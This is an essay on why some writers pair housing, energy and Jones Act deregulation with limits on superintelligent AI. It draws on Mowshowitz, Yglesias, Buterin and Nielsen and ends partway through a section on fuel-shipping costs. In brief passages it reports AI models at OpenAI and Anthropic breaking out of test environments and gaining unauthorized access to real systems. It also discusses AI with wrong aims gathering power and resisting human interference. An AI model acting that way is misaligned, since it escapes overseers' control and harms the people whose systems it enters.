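# Supporting housing, energy and shipping deregulation while backing limits on AI

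## What the two agendas are and how they came to share supporters

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who founded Balsa Research, a small policy group that works to repeal the Jones Act, a 1920 law that keeps foreign ships out of trade between US ports. He also argues for legal limits on the most advanced AI. In *Balsa Update and General Thank You*, Mowshowitz (2023) supports repealing the Jones Act, replacing the main federal law on environmental review and building more homes. In the same piece, he says governments should gain the power to restrict, and if necessary halt, the training of new AI models.

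This can look like a contradiction, because much of his complaint about American law is that building requires too many people's permission, and his AI proposals would add new permission requirements. Other writers, organizations and legislators hold the same pair of views, sometimes under the slogan "build everything except superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The slogan reflects the AI exception, the view that advanced AI deserves strict rules even though government regulates most other technology and construction too much.

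### The abundance agenda

The abundance agenda is a program for making housing, energy, transport and other goods plentiful by removing legal and administrative barriers to supply and making government better at building. The journalist Derek Thompson coined the phrase in *A Simple Plan to Solve All of America's Problems* (The Atlantic, 2022), after waiting outside a library for a rapid COVID test nearly two years into the pandemic. People in Britain and Canada were getting millions of free tests, and regulators there had approved more kits. Thompson called the American shortage a policy choice because officials had been slow to approve and order tests.

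He then argued that much of the US economy had the same problem. Average house prices had risen about 700 percent in the New York area since 1980 and more than 900 percent in San Francisco, and he mostly blamed regulations that stop developers from building taller apartment buildings. If that is right, giving people money for housing does little good, because they bid against each other for the same homes. New York built and opened 28 subway stations between 1900 and 1904, but a century later it took about 17 years to build and open three.

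Some of the barriers are flat requirements, such as those in the Jones Act. A ship carrying cargo between two American ports must be American-built, American-crewed and American-flagged, and Americans must own at least 75 percent of the company's stock. Mowshowitz argues in *Repeal the Jones Act of 1920* that these rules are why the country now moves almost no cargo between its own ports by ocean and builds almost no oceangoing ships.

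More often the barrier is a veto point, meaning any step at which a person, court or agency can stop or delay a project. Each step may be reasonable on its own, but a builder has to get past all of them, while an opponent needs only one. Many of these steps come from permitting, the official approvals a project needs before construction. Others come from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. As Mowshowitz describes it, a developer files the paperwork, opponents sue on the ground that it is inadequate, and no one ever has to decide whether the project is a good idea.

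A housing project in Lafayette, California, a suburb east of Oakland, took twelve years to get through local review and the courts. In March 2011 a developer applied to build 315 apartments, 63 of them affordable, on a 22-acre site. The city spent years on the proposal and at one point considered 44 single-family houses instead, according to the Contra Costa Herald. It also rezoned the land for lower density after the developer had applied. The project then went through review under California's environmental law. The council approved the apartments after nearly nine hours of presentations, comments and deliberation, and attached 56 conditions and 35 pages of measures to reduce the project's effects, as City of Lafayette's *Terraces of Lafayette (Deer Hill)* records. In 2020 a citizens' group sued to overturn the approval. It lost in county court in November 2021, and the appeals court unanimously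 ruled against it a year later. Lamorinda Weekly (2023) reported the end of the litigation in late March 2023.

The opponents lost both of those rulings but still held the project up in court for more than two years. Abundance writers care about delay as much as outright refusal because a developer keeps paying for land, lawyers and loans during a delay. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022) credits the Lafayette fight with a large part in the birth of the YIMBY movement, whose members campaign to legalize more homebuilding. YIMBY stands for "yes in my backyard", a response to the NIMBYs ("not in my backyard"), who oppose new building near their own homes.

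Thompson's phrase caught on partly because an audience for it already existed. In July 2019, Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen called for a new field, "Progress Studies", in an essay in The Atlantic. In Cowen's excerpt on Marginal Revolution, *We need a new science of progress* (2019), they argue that scientific, economic and organizational advances have transformed living standards over two centuries, yet no broad intellectual movement had formed to understand how such advances happen or to speed them up. Responses came quickly, and Collison's list of them includes the online magazine Works in Progress, several newsletters and a chat group open to anyone.

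By October 2024 the abundance agenda had its own think tanks, conferences and newsletters. *Will Anyone Vote for Abundance?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) describes a happy hour with a hundred people whose names were familiar from Twitter. In March 2025 Thompson and Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, published *Abundance*, which became a bestseller. In *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having*, the political scientist Henry Farrell reads the book as an extended question about whether supply can solve America's problems, and takes it as a way of looking at problems more than a list of policies. Thompson told Publishers Weekly that in 2022 he had mainly been thinking about medical supplies, housing and energy, and that reporting for the book led him to apply the idea to science and technology generally.

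That widening matters for AI because the agenda as Klein and Thompson wrote it doesn't single AI out for restriction, so people who hold the AI exception got it from somewhere else. If anything, the original agenda favors AI. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile account of the movement, points out that the book opens with an imagined future that depends on widely shared wealth from AI.

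### The ladder of AI restrictions

An AI restriction is any binding limit on developing or releasing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The proposals differ so much in strength that "regulating AI" tells a listener very little. From weakest to strongest, they run roughly like this:

1. Publishing safety plans: a developer must say in public how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.
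2. Incident reporting: it must tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong.
3. Outside audits: people who do not work for the developer check whether it follows its own plan.
4. Approval before release: the developer needs the government's consent before the public can use a model.
5. A pause: developers must stop making more capable models for a time.
6. A ban on superintelligence: nobody may build it at all.

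On the first three rungs, the developer still decides what to build and when to release it, but from the fourth rung up, someone else can refuse permission. Pre-release approval is therefore a veto point, just as a hearing before the Lafayette city council is, and anyone who holds both views has to explain why the approval is worth having and the hearing isn't.

Mowshowitz's 2023 position combined measures of different strictness. He asked for registration of large data centers (buildings full of computers for training and running AI) and of training runs above a certain size, for which he suggested 10^26 arithmetic operations. Safeguards would tighten as a model's projected abilities grew, up to a halt until developers knew how to proceed safely. He accepted that this would in practice ban sufficiently capable open models, whose files anyone can download, because nobody can recall a model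 after its release.

Demands this strong come mostly from people who believe that advanced AI carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They usually fear that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. The mathematician I. J. Good imagined such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. If it came quickly, AI systems might become far more capable than people before anyone had learned how to give the systems reliable aims. A system with the wrong aims could then have reasons to gather power and resources and to stop people from interfering. Many informed people doubt parts of this account. The economics writer Noah Smith reports that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco centers on recursive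 self-improvement, but in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) he suspects that this is the wrong thing to argue about. He had earlier published a guest essay by Ramez Naam, who believes that no such explosion is imminent.

### Why the same people turn up in both

The overlap comes from three related communities. Rationalists are an online community, centered on the forum LessWrong, who try to reason explicitly about probabilities. They took up the danger from AI long before most people had heard of it. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many of them concluded that preventing human extinction is among the best uses of both. The third community is the progress writers who gathered around the Collison and Cowen essay. The New Republic describes progress studies as having mixed over the years with the other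 two, as well as with libertarianism and the pro-building wing of the left.

Much of the overlap between the two agendas' supporters occurs on blogs. Mowshowitz writes about AI most weeks, and the same readers get his housing posts. *Housing Roundup #7*, which he shared with the rationalist forum, opens with "Legalize housing". Those readers also fund the shipping work of Balsa Research, which says the overwhelming majority of its support comes from private citizens who follow his blog, which has over 30,000 subscribers.

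Personal acquaintance also helped the two agendas come to share supporters. Matthew Yglesias, a columnist who has long argued for more homebuilding, recalls in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* (2026) that he hosted the journalist Kelsey Piper on a podcast in March 2021 so that she could make the case for caring about AI safety. Soon afterward he talked with Holden Karnofsky, whom he had known for years, about Karnofsky's own move into the subject. Both conversations took place well before ChatGPT came out. Yglesias was already familiar with the worry when it became national news, and he thinks that familiarity made him slow to recognize it as news.

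Karnofsky also connects the two agendas through funding. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has long been among the largest funders of AI safety work. After *Abundance* came out, the organization announced a $120 million fund to advance abundance ideas, and The New Republic reports that Collison put up half. This is decent evidence that the two causes share patrons but weak evidence that the patrons favor an AI exception, since a donor can fund safety research and housing reform without wanting a law against superintelligence. The New Republic uses the same grants, together with money from AI companies and their investors, to argue that the abundance movement is too close to the AI industry.

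A shared way of reasoning probably explains more. People in these circles like to weigh the burdens a rule imposes against the harm it prevents and how likely that harm was. Under Mowshowitz's plan for replacing NEPA, for example, a developer would commission an independent cost-benefit analysis, with a fixed deadline and a budget tied to the size of the project, and a panel of the main stakeholders would read it and vote. People harmed by the project could still win compensation in court, but they could not stop construction. Someone who reasons this way about a transmission line will tend to find that delay does more harm than it prevents. If they also think there is even a few percent chance that AI causes human extinction, they will reach a very different conclusion about AI.

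Mowshowitz suggests another connection, though it is more of a hunch. He thinks a country that fixes its obvious mistakes becomes better equipped to handle AI and, in his words, "knows it can do sensible things". In the housing post, he adds that people with enough housing to picture a good future would think better of AI. He gives no evidence for either claim, and both seem hard to test.

### AI politics in late 2026

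Few voters had reason to care about this until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, said he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at the two companies, and he wrote on X that they "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press report in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Calcalist's *“Gambling with our lives”* reported that he also argued that preventing a global race might eventually take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which puts him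 on the fifth rung.

Other insiders had said similar things for years. Yglesias thinks Coxon's warning had an effect because most people assume that anyone who truly believed AI might kill everyone would stop building it, and Coxon did stop. Madison Mills of Axios interviewed him the next day and reported in *Scoop* (Mills 2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, forfeiting shares that would have vested two months later, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared what competition would push it to do. His resignation is therefore good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but much weaker evidence of whether they are right.

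Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (getting AI systems to have the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government in a statement to help pace the technology's progress.

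In an NBC exit poll of the November midterm elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, compiled the results in *The AI factions* (2026). Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by political committees focused on AI, including $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules. The main industry-funded network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Scott Wiener, a California state senator known for both housing and AI laws, won a seat in Congress. Gage warns against reading too much into the record of the groups that campaigned against industry-friendly candidates, since most of their targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The industry also lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, across ten states, and those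 results are harder to attribute to party.

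## The case for building everything except superintelligence

The midterm results suggest that many voters worry about AI, but public worry alone doesn't justify treating AI differently from apartments, power lines and ships. People who want to limit AI while deregulating the rest usually offer several other, independent arguments.

The slogan has no obvious author, but Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to it in substance in *Being Against Handoverism*. "Handoverism" is his word for planning to let AI systems take charge. He thinks AI companies have no better plan, even though most of their leaders know that people don't want it. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as doomed, which is "to not build superintelligent AIs in the first place", though he would welcome a better one. He objects to superintelligence in particular. In 2023 he listed everyday uses of AI, along with housing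 and energy, among the things that need more progress.

### A good average does not vouch for every invention

In October 2023 Yglesias described a mistake he kept noticing, which he called the techno-optimist's fallacy. The fallacy is to observe, correctly, that technology has probably done more than anything else to improve human life, and to conclude that every particular technology must be good. He had abandoned several drafts on the subject because he doubted anyone believed this, but he finished one after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that seemed to endorse it.

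Yglesias's counterexamples are easy to accept. Fentanyl producers have become much more productive over the past decade, and that has been bad. Cigarettes were a harmful innovation. Nobody wants Walmart to sell tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear power is the most useful example because Yglesias agrees with the optimists about it. He thinks activists in the 1970s pushed regulation so far that reactors stopped making economic sense, and that the world is dirtier as a result. But he still wouldn't let a plant dump its waste into the sewer. A person can think an industry is badly overregulated and still want some regulation.

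Yglesias (2026) returned to the subject this spring in *Technological progress isn't always good*, which concedes that the optimists are right in the vast majority of cases. But nearly all of those cases come from the past 250 years and from arguments within industrializing societies. Ships that could cross the Atlantic were a disaster for the Inca, and things didn't work out for them in the long run either.

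Yglesias's other example, farming, may be more troubling. Farming produces more food per acre, so farming societies grew denser and could feed full-time warriors, who drove hunter-gatherers off the good land. Farming spread nearly everywhere crops would grow, although he thinks the outcomes that came with it were "overwhelmingly worse". If he's right, a technology can spread because its users defeat everyone else, whether or not it improves anyone's life. He has also judged abundance by whether it improves people's lives. The Niskanen Center, a think tank where he holds a position, quotes him pointing out that policies to make alcohol more abundant would be easy to devise and bad.

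A contributor to a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about pausing AI reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Rationalists use "bucket error" for the mistake of treating separate things as one, as when a child thinks that misspelling a word means she can't be a writer. The contributor thinks it is a bucket error to group plows, glucose monitors and computer viruses together as "technology". Governments have restricted chemical weapons without holding the world back. If a superintelligent AI belongs with weapons or alien minds at least as much as with plows, we can learn little about it from the history of plows.

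One commenter agreed with the logic but thought that many people, perhaps most, are biased against new technology while happily using whatever was new ten years ago. This commenter saw "technology is good" as a rule like "lying is bad", which has exceptions but should take strong evidence to override. Another argued that because nobody has a superintelligence to test, putting AI in the same category as "self-replicating bioweapons" assumes the conclusion, and that it is more honest to use the broadest category available.

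The second objection seems weaker to me than the first, because grouping AI with "all technology" is also a choice. The first puts the burden of proof on people who want an exception, and most of them would probably accept that. The commenter who raised it also thought the existential risk from AI was far too high. The fallacy shows only that the general record of technology can't settle the question, so someone has to look at AI in particular.

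### Mistakes that nobody could correct

People who make an exception for AI usually begin by arguing that its harms could be irreversible. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has described how one version of a technology normally causes a problem and the next version fixes it, provided people make the effort. Thousands of Londoners died in the smog of 1952, and the city's air is now far cleaner. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to stop destroying it.

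Mistakes in housing and shipping can usually be corrected. A city can renovate or demolish a bad apartment block. If Congress repealed the Jones Act and regretted it, it could pass the law again. Trial and error works well in areas like these, and requiring certainty in advance mostly prevents people from learning.

The pattern of fixing problems after they appear depends on having survivors. Buterin points out that even a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would leave islands of civilization that could rebuild, while a superintelligence that turned against people might leave nobody. A LessWrong reader objected that smog, acid rain and ozone loss, which Buterin uses as examples, had all been around for years before anyone fixed them. If the first serious mistake is big and fast enough, there may be no chance to correct it.

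The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, argues in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The co-authors include Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known figure. They reason that AI abilities won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligent system would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones.

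Whether AI can be corrected like everything else depends largely on how fast its abilities grow. Another LessWrong commenter imagined that extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns. An AI that escaped would then be only somewhat more capable than the older versions still under human control, and people who held most of the computers and weapons could use those versions to defeat it. The break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic this summer are consistent with this, since both companies survived and announced them, but they are little evidence about a system far more capable than its makers.

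The argument from irreversibility is also awkward for people who dislike environmental review, because environmentalists made it first. NEPA requires agencies to list any irreversible commitment of resources that a project would involve. A dam, for example, can permanently flood a valley or drive a fish species extinct. So the AI exception can't rest on irreversibility alone. It also needs a claim about how much would be lost, and by whom.

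### Who bears the harm

When a city blocks an apartment building, it mostly benefits the neighbors, who keep their view and parking, at the expense of would-be tenants, most of whom don't live there yet and can't vote there. Yglesias acknowledges that blocking a technology can help someone whose income it threatens, but writes that "you cannot make society better off that way." The Jones Act looks similar, since it shields American shipyards and crews from competition and customers pay for it.

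An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, including people who had never used a chatbot, so a rule that prevented one would protect the general public. That doesn't justify every limit on AI. A law that stopped AI from preparing tax returns would mainly protect accountants, so by this reasoning it should be opposed, like the Jones Act.

Who bears the harm also explains why these writers would accept compensation after the fact for construction projects but require permission in advance for superintelligence. Mowshowitz's proposal to replace NEPA with compensation alone could work because the court, the developer and the injured party all still exist after the harm. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or collect damages, so the law can only act beforehand.

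But restricting AI also harms people who can't easily speak up. Buterin thinks American drug regulators are far too slow, and he complains that medical ethicists treat 20 deaths in an experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. If advanced AI would bring cures sooner, the patients who die waiting are as easy to overlook as the people who would have lived in an apartment block that was never built. Any argument for or against limits therefore has to compare the losses on both sides.

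### How abundance might make caution easier

Mowshowitz argues for pursuing both agendas together. In 2023 he imagined a single dial controlling how freely people may build and invent. Some of his opponents think this is the real choice, because no narrow exception is politically possible. Mowshowitz said that if he had only that dial, he would turn it up and accept the danger from AI. Then he imagined two dials, one for AI and the other for everything else. If people could turn the second one all the way up, he wrote, "there would be less pressure to keep the AI one at 10".

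He gives a mechanism for this claim, which he did not do for his hunch about a country that fixes its obvious mistakes. He thinks that people who favor progress have been losing almost everywhere, so they defend AI as their last best hope, whatever the risk. If they could also build homes and power plants, fewer of their hopes would depend on AI. He also thinks that people with some slack in their lives would find it easier to speak up when something seemed wrong. He therefore proposed a trade in which people worried about extinction would campaign harder for housing and energy, while champions of progress would shift their effort to those subjects and stop ridiculing the worry in public.

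I find this the weakest of the four arguments. Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic, was worried about competition between AI companies, and it's hard to see how cheaper apartments would ease it. More abundant electricity would speed AI up, because training a model takes a lot of it. Mowshowitz admits that in some futures, speeding up all technological progress together gets everyone killed sooner. The argument is more plausible for governments than for companies, because a government may be more willing to forgo some growth from AI if it has strong growth in construction and energy than if it has no other source of growth.

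### Weighing the risk against the delay

The first three arguments fit into a single rule. Restrict a technology when:

(reduction in the probability of catastrophe) × (value lost in a catastrophe) > (years of delay) × (yearly benefit forgone) + (cost of restrictions spreading to other technologies)

In a housing example with invented numbers, a longer review lowers the chance of a serious design flaw by 5 percentage points, and the flaw would cost $20 million to fix. The review is then worth $1 million. If it delays the building by five years, and the building would have provided $3 million a year in benefits, the delay costs $15 million, so the city should skip the longer review.

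Now apply the rule to AI, again with invented numbers, using one year of the world's current output as the unit. Suppose a restriction lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a catastrophe would cost 500 units. The restriction is worth 10 units. Suppose also that it delays advanced AI by five years, that AI would have added 1 unit a year, and that the restriction's spread to other technologies costs 2 units. The total cost is 7, so the restriction passes. It doesn't pass by much, and changing any one number can reverse the verdict:

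| Change from the starting case | Expected loss avoided | Cost of restricting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 | Restrict |
| Probability falls by 1 point, not 2 | 5 | 7 | Don't restrict |
| Catastrophe costs 300 units, not 500 | 6 | 7 | Don't restrict |
| Delay lasts 10 years, not 5 | 10 | 12 | Don't restrict |
| AI would add 2 units a year, not 1 | 10 | 12 | Don't restrict |
| Spread to other technologies costs 6 units, not 2 | 10 | 11 | Don't restrict |
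| Catastrophe costs 1,000,000 units | 20,000 | 7 | Restrict |

The housing review therefore fails under the same rule that the AI restriction passes, at least with the starting numbers. Someone can hold both views without contradicting themselves, though they may have the numbers wrong.

People disagree most about the probability. Bensinger and colleagues report that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has suggested 10 percent over 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments, but has also said he puts the risk above 50 percent. Many other people put it near zero, and Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, thinks this disagreement usually divides the two camps. In his account, most AI "optimists" doubt that superintelligence is coming, rather than having weighed its danger and accepted it, and they argue about AI much as they argued about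 crypto.

That doubt is now harder to sustain. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, in 2026. But he also describes the view that AI will keep improving without yet replacing everything people do, and on that view the case for a ban is much weaker.

The rule depends on how much a restriction lowers the probability, which can be very little even when the danger is great. Someone who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and that China will build it if America stops should conclude that an American ban would not lower the probability at all. A pause also only postpones the risk if nobody has learned anything by the time it ends. This is why some proposals look more like arms-control treaties than building codes. *Introducing Plan A*, published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral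 Codex Ten, describes a deal between the United States and China to move almost all AI chips into licensed data centers. Each country could send auditors to the other's sites, and monitoring technology would detect cheating by either country, though it would take a year or two to get ready.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, argues that AI progress depends on self-reinforcing investment that would be difficult to restart, so a pause probably means an AI winter, a long stretch with little money or progress. A planned delay of five years could turn into decades. Wolajacy also thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate existential risk. If so, a moderate existential risk can't justify a permanent ban, and supporters of a pause need to say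 how it would end.

Supporters of this position can respond that banning only superintelligence would give up fewer of AI's benefits than banning all AI, because AI doesn't need the autonomy and generality of a superintelligence to help with medicine or science. The difference is hard to estimate, and it would be small if most of the cures would have come from the banned systems.

The result also depends on the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because extinction would also rule out everyone who might otherwise live later. The last row of the table follows this reasoning, and there cutting the probability by seven in a million would be enough to break even. People who count mainly those alive today put a much lower value on what would be lost, and they have more reason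 to mind a delay, since some of those people will die during it.

I don't think the last row should persuade anyone by itself. The rule would let a campaigner block nearly anything by telling a story that ends in extinction, and opponents of nuclear power could have used it in the 1970s. Buterin says everyone should be wary of speculative stories with many steps. He takes the one about superintelligence seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny, but he claims only that it's worth worrying about "at least a little bit".

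### Defensive acceleration

Buterin's position is close to the AI exception but not the same. He set it out in "My techno-optimism", an essay responding to Andreessen's manifesto (Fortune, 2023). He finds arguments for slowing technology uncomfortable and thinks that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. But he cares about the direction of progress as well as its speed, and he doesn't expect the profit motive to lead to the right direction.

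Vitalik Buterin's proposal, defensive acceleration or d/acc, is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves and discourage those that make attacks easier. The "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and differential. Vaccines, clean indoor air, secure phones and robust supply chains all count as defense. So does Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, which favors notes that people across the political spectrum approve. Part of the appeal is that good defenses reduce the need for coercion. For example, governments wouldn't need mandates if indoor air were clean enough to stop a virus from spreading.

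Buterin therefore judges a technology by whether it favors attackers and whether it concentrates power. The AI exception instead depends on whether a technology could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Nuclear power passes Buterin's test, but nuclear weapons fail it. Both tests would probably give the same result for most buildings and power lines.

They disagree about AI, because Buterin fears regulators almost as much as the technology. In 2023 he asked people on three social media platforms whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single group with a ten-year lead. Delay won all nine comparisons, seven of them by at least two to one, though small social media polls are weak evidence of wider public opinion. He took the results as a warning about licensing schemes that leave AI to a handful of companies. He wondered whether people might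 prefer to ban the most advanced research outright, perhaps with an exception for medicine, and require every model that remained legal to be published.

He has since become more specific. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) summarizes a follow-up essay that proposes starting with legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI. The essay also proposes creating a way to trigger a worldwide "soft pause" through the hardware, cutting available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. Although he dislikes restrictions, this proposal puts him on the fifth rung of the ladder in section 1.

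In his latest essay, Buterin disagrees with Scott Alexander, whom he has admired since he was a teenager, about a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). It asks employees who think their AI company is being reckless to quit and tell the world, roughly as Coxon did. Alexander opposes making this the main strategy. He wants to keep open what he calls Plan C, in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks this is equivalent to the cruder plan of winning the race for America, because both assume that "we are the good guys" and should get there first.

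Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sides with Buterin on this, but notes that Alexander still supports a global pause and that the practical differences are smaller than they look. All three would apparently prefer everyone to stop together. They disagree about what a worried person inside an AI company should do without an agreement to stop.

Buterin and Mowshowitz disagree about open models. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin's alternative to Plan C includes stronger defenses across society and wider access to open models. Mowshowitz was ready to ban the most capable of these models. Publishing models helps if the main danger is a small group with too much power, but it is close to the worst thing a company could do if the main danger is a system that nobody can recall.

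### Recipes for ruin

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Michael Nielsen (2023) praised Buterin for combining ideas that people often think are in tension. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, worked on AI for several years and then began to doubt that he should have. He considered taking his book about neural networks offline.

A year later, Nielsen (2024) took a darker view of the problem in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* He asks whether scientists will ever find a "recipe for ruin", something simple and cheap that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but the atomic bomb would have sounded absurd a few decades before Hiroshima. Nielsen expects that under existing institutions someone will eventually find such a recipe, and he thinks superintelligence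 would make that happen much sooner.

Some recipes might be "dominant", his term for those that are extremely hard to defend against, no matter what other technology people have. Such recipes would be a problem for defensive acceleration, because better defenses wouldn't help. He suspects the only protection may be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them.

Nielsen also doesn't think solving the control problem would make superintelligence safe. An AI that obeyed its owner perfectly could do terrible harm if the owner were Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that tried to acquire weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. He worries about how much power the system gives its user, whoever that is. He has the same worry about brain-computer interfaces, which Buterin hopes will help people keep up with AI.

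This strengthens the case against superintelligence but weakens the case for building everything else, since some of the danger would come from biology or physics. Mowshowitz seems to agree at least in part, since his 2023 examples of things to restrain included chemical weapons and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. So even some supporters of building "everything except superintelligence" would make other exceptions. Nielsen still ends up close to that position in practice. He writes that he would probably leave the broader problem to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon.

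He admits that all of this is hard to prove. People don't need a superintelligence to discover a route to extinction that they can already describe in detail, and anyone who found a convincing route would be wise not to publish it. He grants that skeptics may reasonably ask for more. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could name the materials and explain the chain reaction, but nobody has yet explained how a superintelligence would cause human extinction in comparable detail.

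## Writers and organizations that work on both

Few people who make these arguments work on both deregulation and limits on AI. The clearest case is Balsa Research, whose plans Mowshowitz described in his December 2023 letter to supporters.

### Balsa Research

Mowshowitz gave mostly practical reasons for starting with the Jones Act. He wanted to work on problems where nobody was doing the important groundwork, and he thought existing attempts to reform the law were flawed. He also expected repeal to bring large gains and hurt so few people that the winners could fully compensate them. Most of the opposition came from unions, and he hoped to offer them a deal. He called the project "a big swing" for a small group and said Balsa would change course if he turned out to be wrong.

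On housing, he wanted to work in Washington, because YIMBY groups were already doing well in cities and states. Homeowners who believe that American homes cost too much can still fight an apartment block on their own street, and city councils mostly hear those local objections. Congress can vote on housing costs as a national problem. The federal government also has tools that cities lack, such as its influence over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders. He thought his plan to replace NEPA was even less likely to succeed, but he wanted someone to write out a full alternative for people to debate.

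AI was the fourth cause, which he hadn't planned on when Balsa got its first funding a year earlier. He wanted other countries to adopt his proposed limits on training too, but he thought it would be a mistake for Balsa to campaign for them, because other groups already did and could do more good with the money.

The letter connects the two halves partly through his hunch that a saner country would handle AI better. More substantially, he argued that if anyone can download a model capable of terrible things, the government will end up policing every computer. Controlling the few companies able to train such a model would let it leave everyone else alone. People who dislike regulation can accept this argument because it presents one strict rule as a way to avoid thousands of intrusive ones. The argument works only while training a dangerous model remains too expensive for most people.

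Balsa has since worked only on deregulation. In November 2026 the home page of Balsa Research listed maritime policy as its current focus and NEPA and housing as other research areas, with no mention of AI. The group doesn't lobby, even on shipping. Balsa Research's *Current Thinking Around the Jones Act*, last updated in April 2026, explains that a century of direct advocacy has achieved little because a few shipyards and carriers gain a lot from the law, while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else. The group expects rising costs and other pressures to bring down the law eventually, and wants to have research and a draft bill ready when that happens.

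In early 2025 Balsa Research interrupted this work to fight a proposal that would have applied rules like the Jones Act's to exports. The US Trade Representative, the official who advises the president on trade, wanted American-built, American-flagged ships to carry 20 percent of the country's exports. According to *Springtime in DC* (2025), an account by Balsa's only full-time employee, the existing ships of this kind could carry about 2 percent of current seaborne exports. For that to make up 20 percent, seaborne exports would have to fall to about a tenth of their current level or less. Only four American shipyards could build large oceangoing merchant ships, and they took 52 months on average to deliver one.

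The employee first tried to find someone else making this point, so that Balsa could stay out of it. The carmakers' trade group had asked only for a delay of at least seven years. A 60-page economic analysis, submitted by the National Retail Federation with many other trade associations, admitted that the rule would in effect restrict exports, but its model assumed that the missing ships existed. Balsa also estimated the chance that the rule would go through, starting from one in three because the first Trump administration had used the same legal power six times and succeeded twice.

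Balsa testified in late March 2025. About a month later, the Trade Representative dropped nearly all of the requirement, keeping it only for liquefied natural gas. Balsa claims a modest 1 to 3 percent of the credit, though nobody can really check that figure. Several other comments had also pointed out the shortage of American ships. Even 1 percent could justify a few weeks of one person's time. Balsa estimated that about $600 billion a year in exports was at risk, and 1 percent of a one-in-three chance of losing them comes to about $2 billion, although six earlier cases are too few to estimate the odds reliably.

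### How the Jones Act raises prices

The best-measured cost of the Jones Act is in fuel. Much of the country's refining is done along the Gulf of Mexico, far from drivers on the East Coast. A tanker could carry the fuel around Florida, but a ship that complies with the act can cost up to three times as much as a foreign one. Gulf refiners therefore export large amounts of fuel, some of it as far as Asia, while the East Coast imports the same fuels from across the Atlantic.

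Kellogg and Sweeney (2025), in *Impacts of the Jones Act on U.S. Petroleum Markets*, estimated what would have happened in 2018 and 2019 without the Jones Act. Foreign ships could not legally carry fuel from the Gulf to the East Coast, so Kellogg and Sweeney inferred the price of that trip from what foreign tankers charged to carry fuel from the Gulf to Canada, Latin America and Rotterdam. They then checked, for each fuel in each month, whether a Gulf exporter would have earned more by selling to the East Coast.

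Gasoline, for example, sold for an average of $2.19 a barrel more on the East Coast than on the Gulf Coast. A foreign tanker could have carried it from Houston to Port Canaveral, Florida, for about $1.23 a barrel, leaving a profit of 96 cents. At three times that shipping cost, the same trip would lose $1.50 a barrel.

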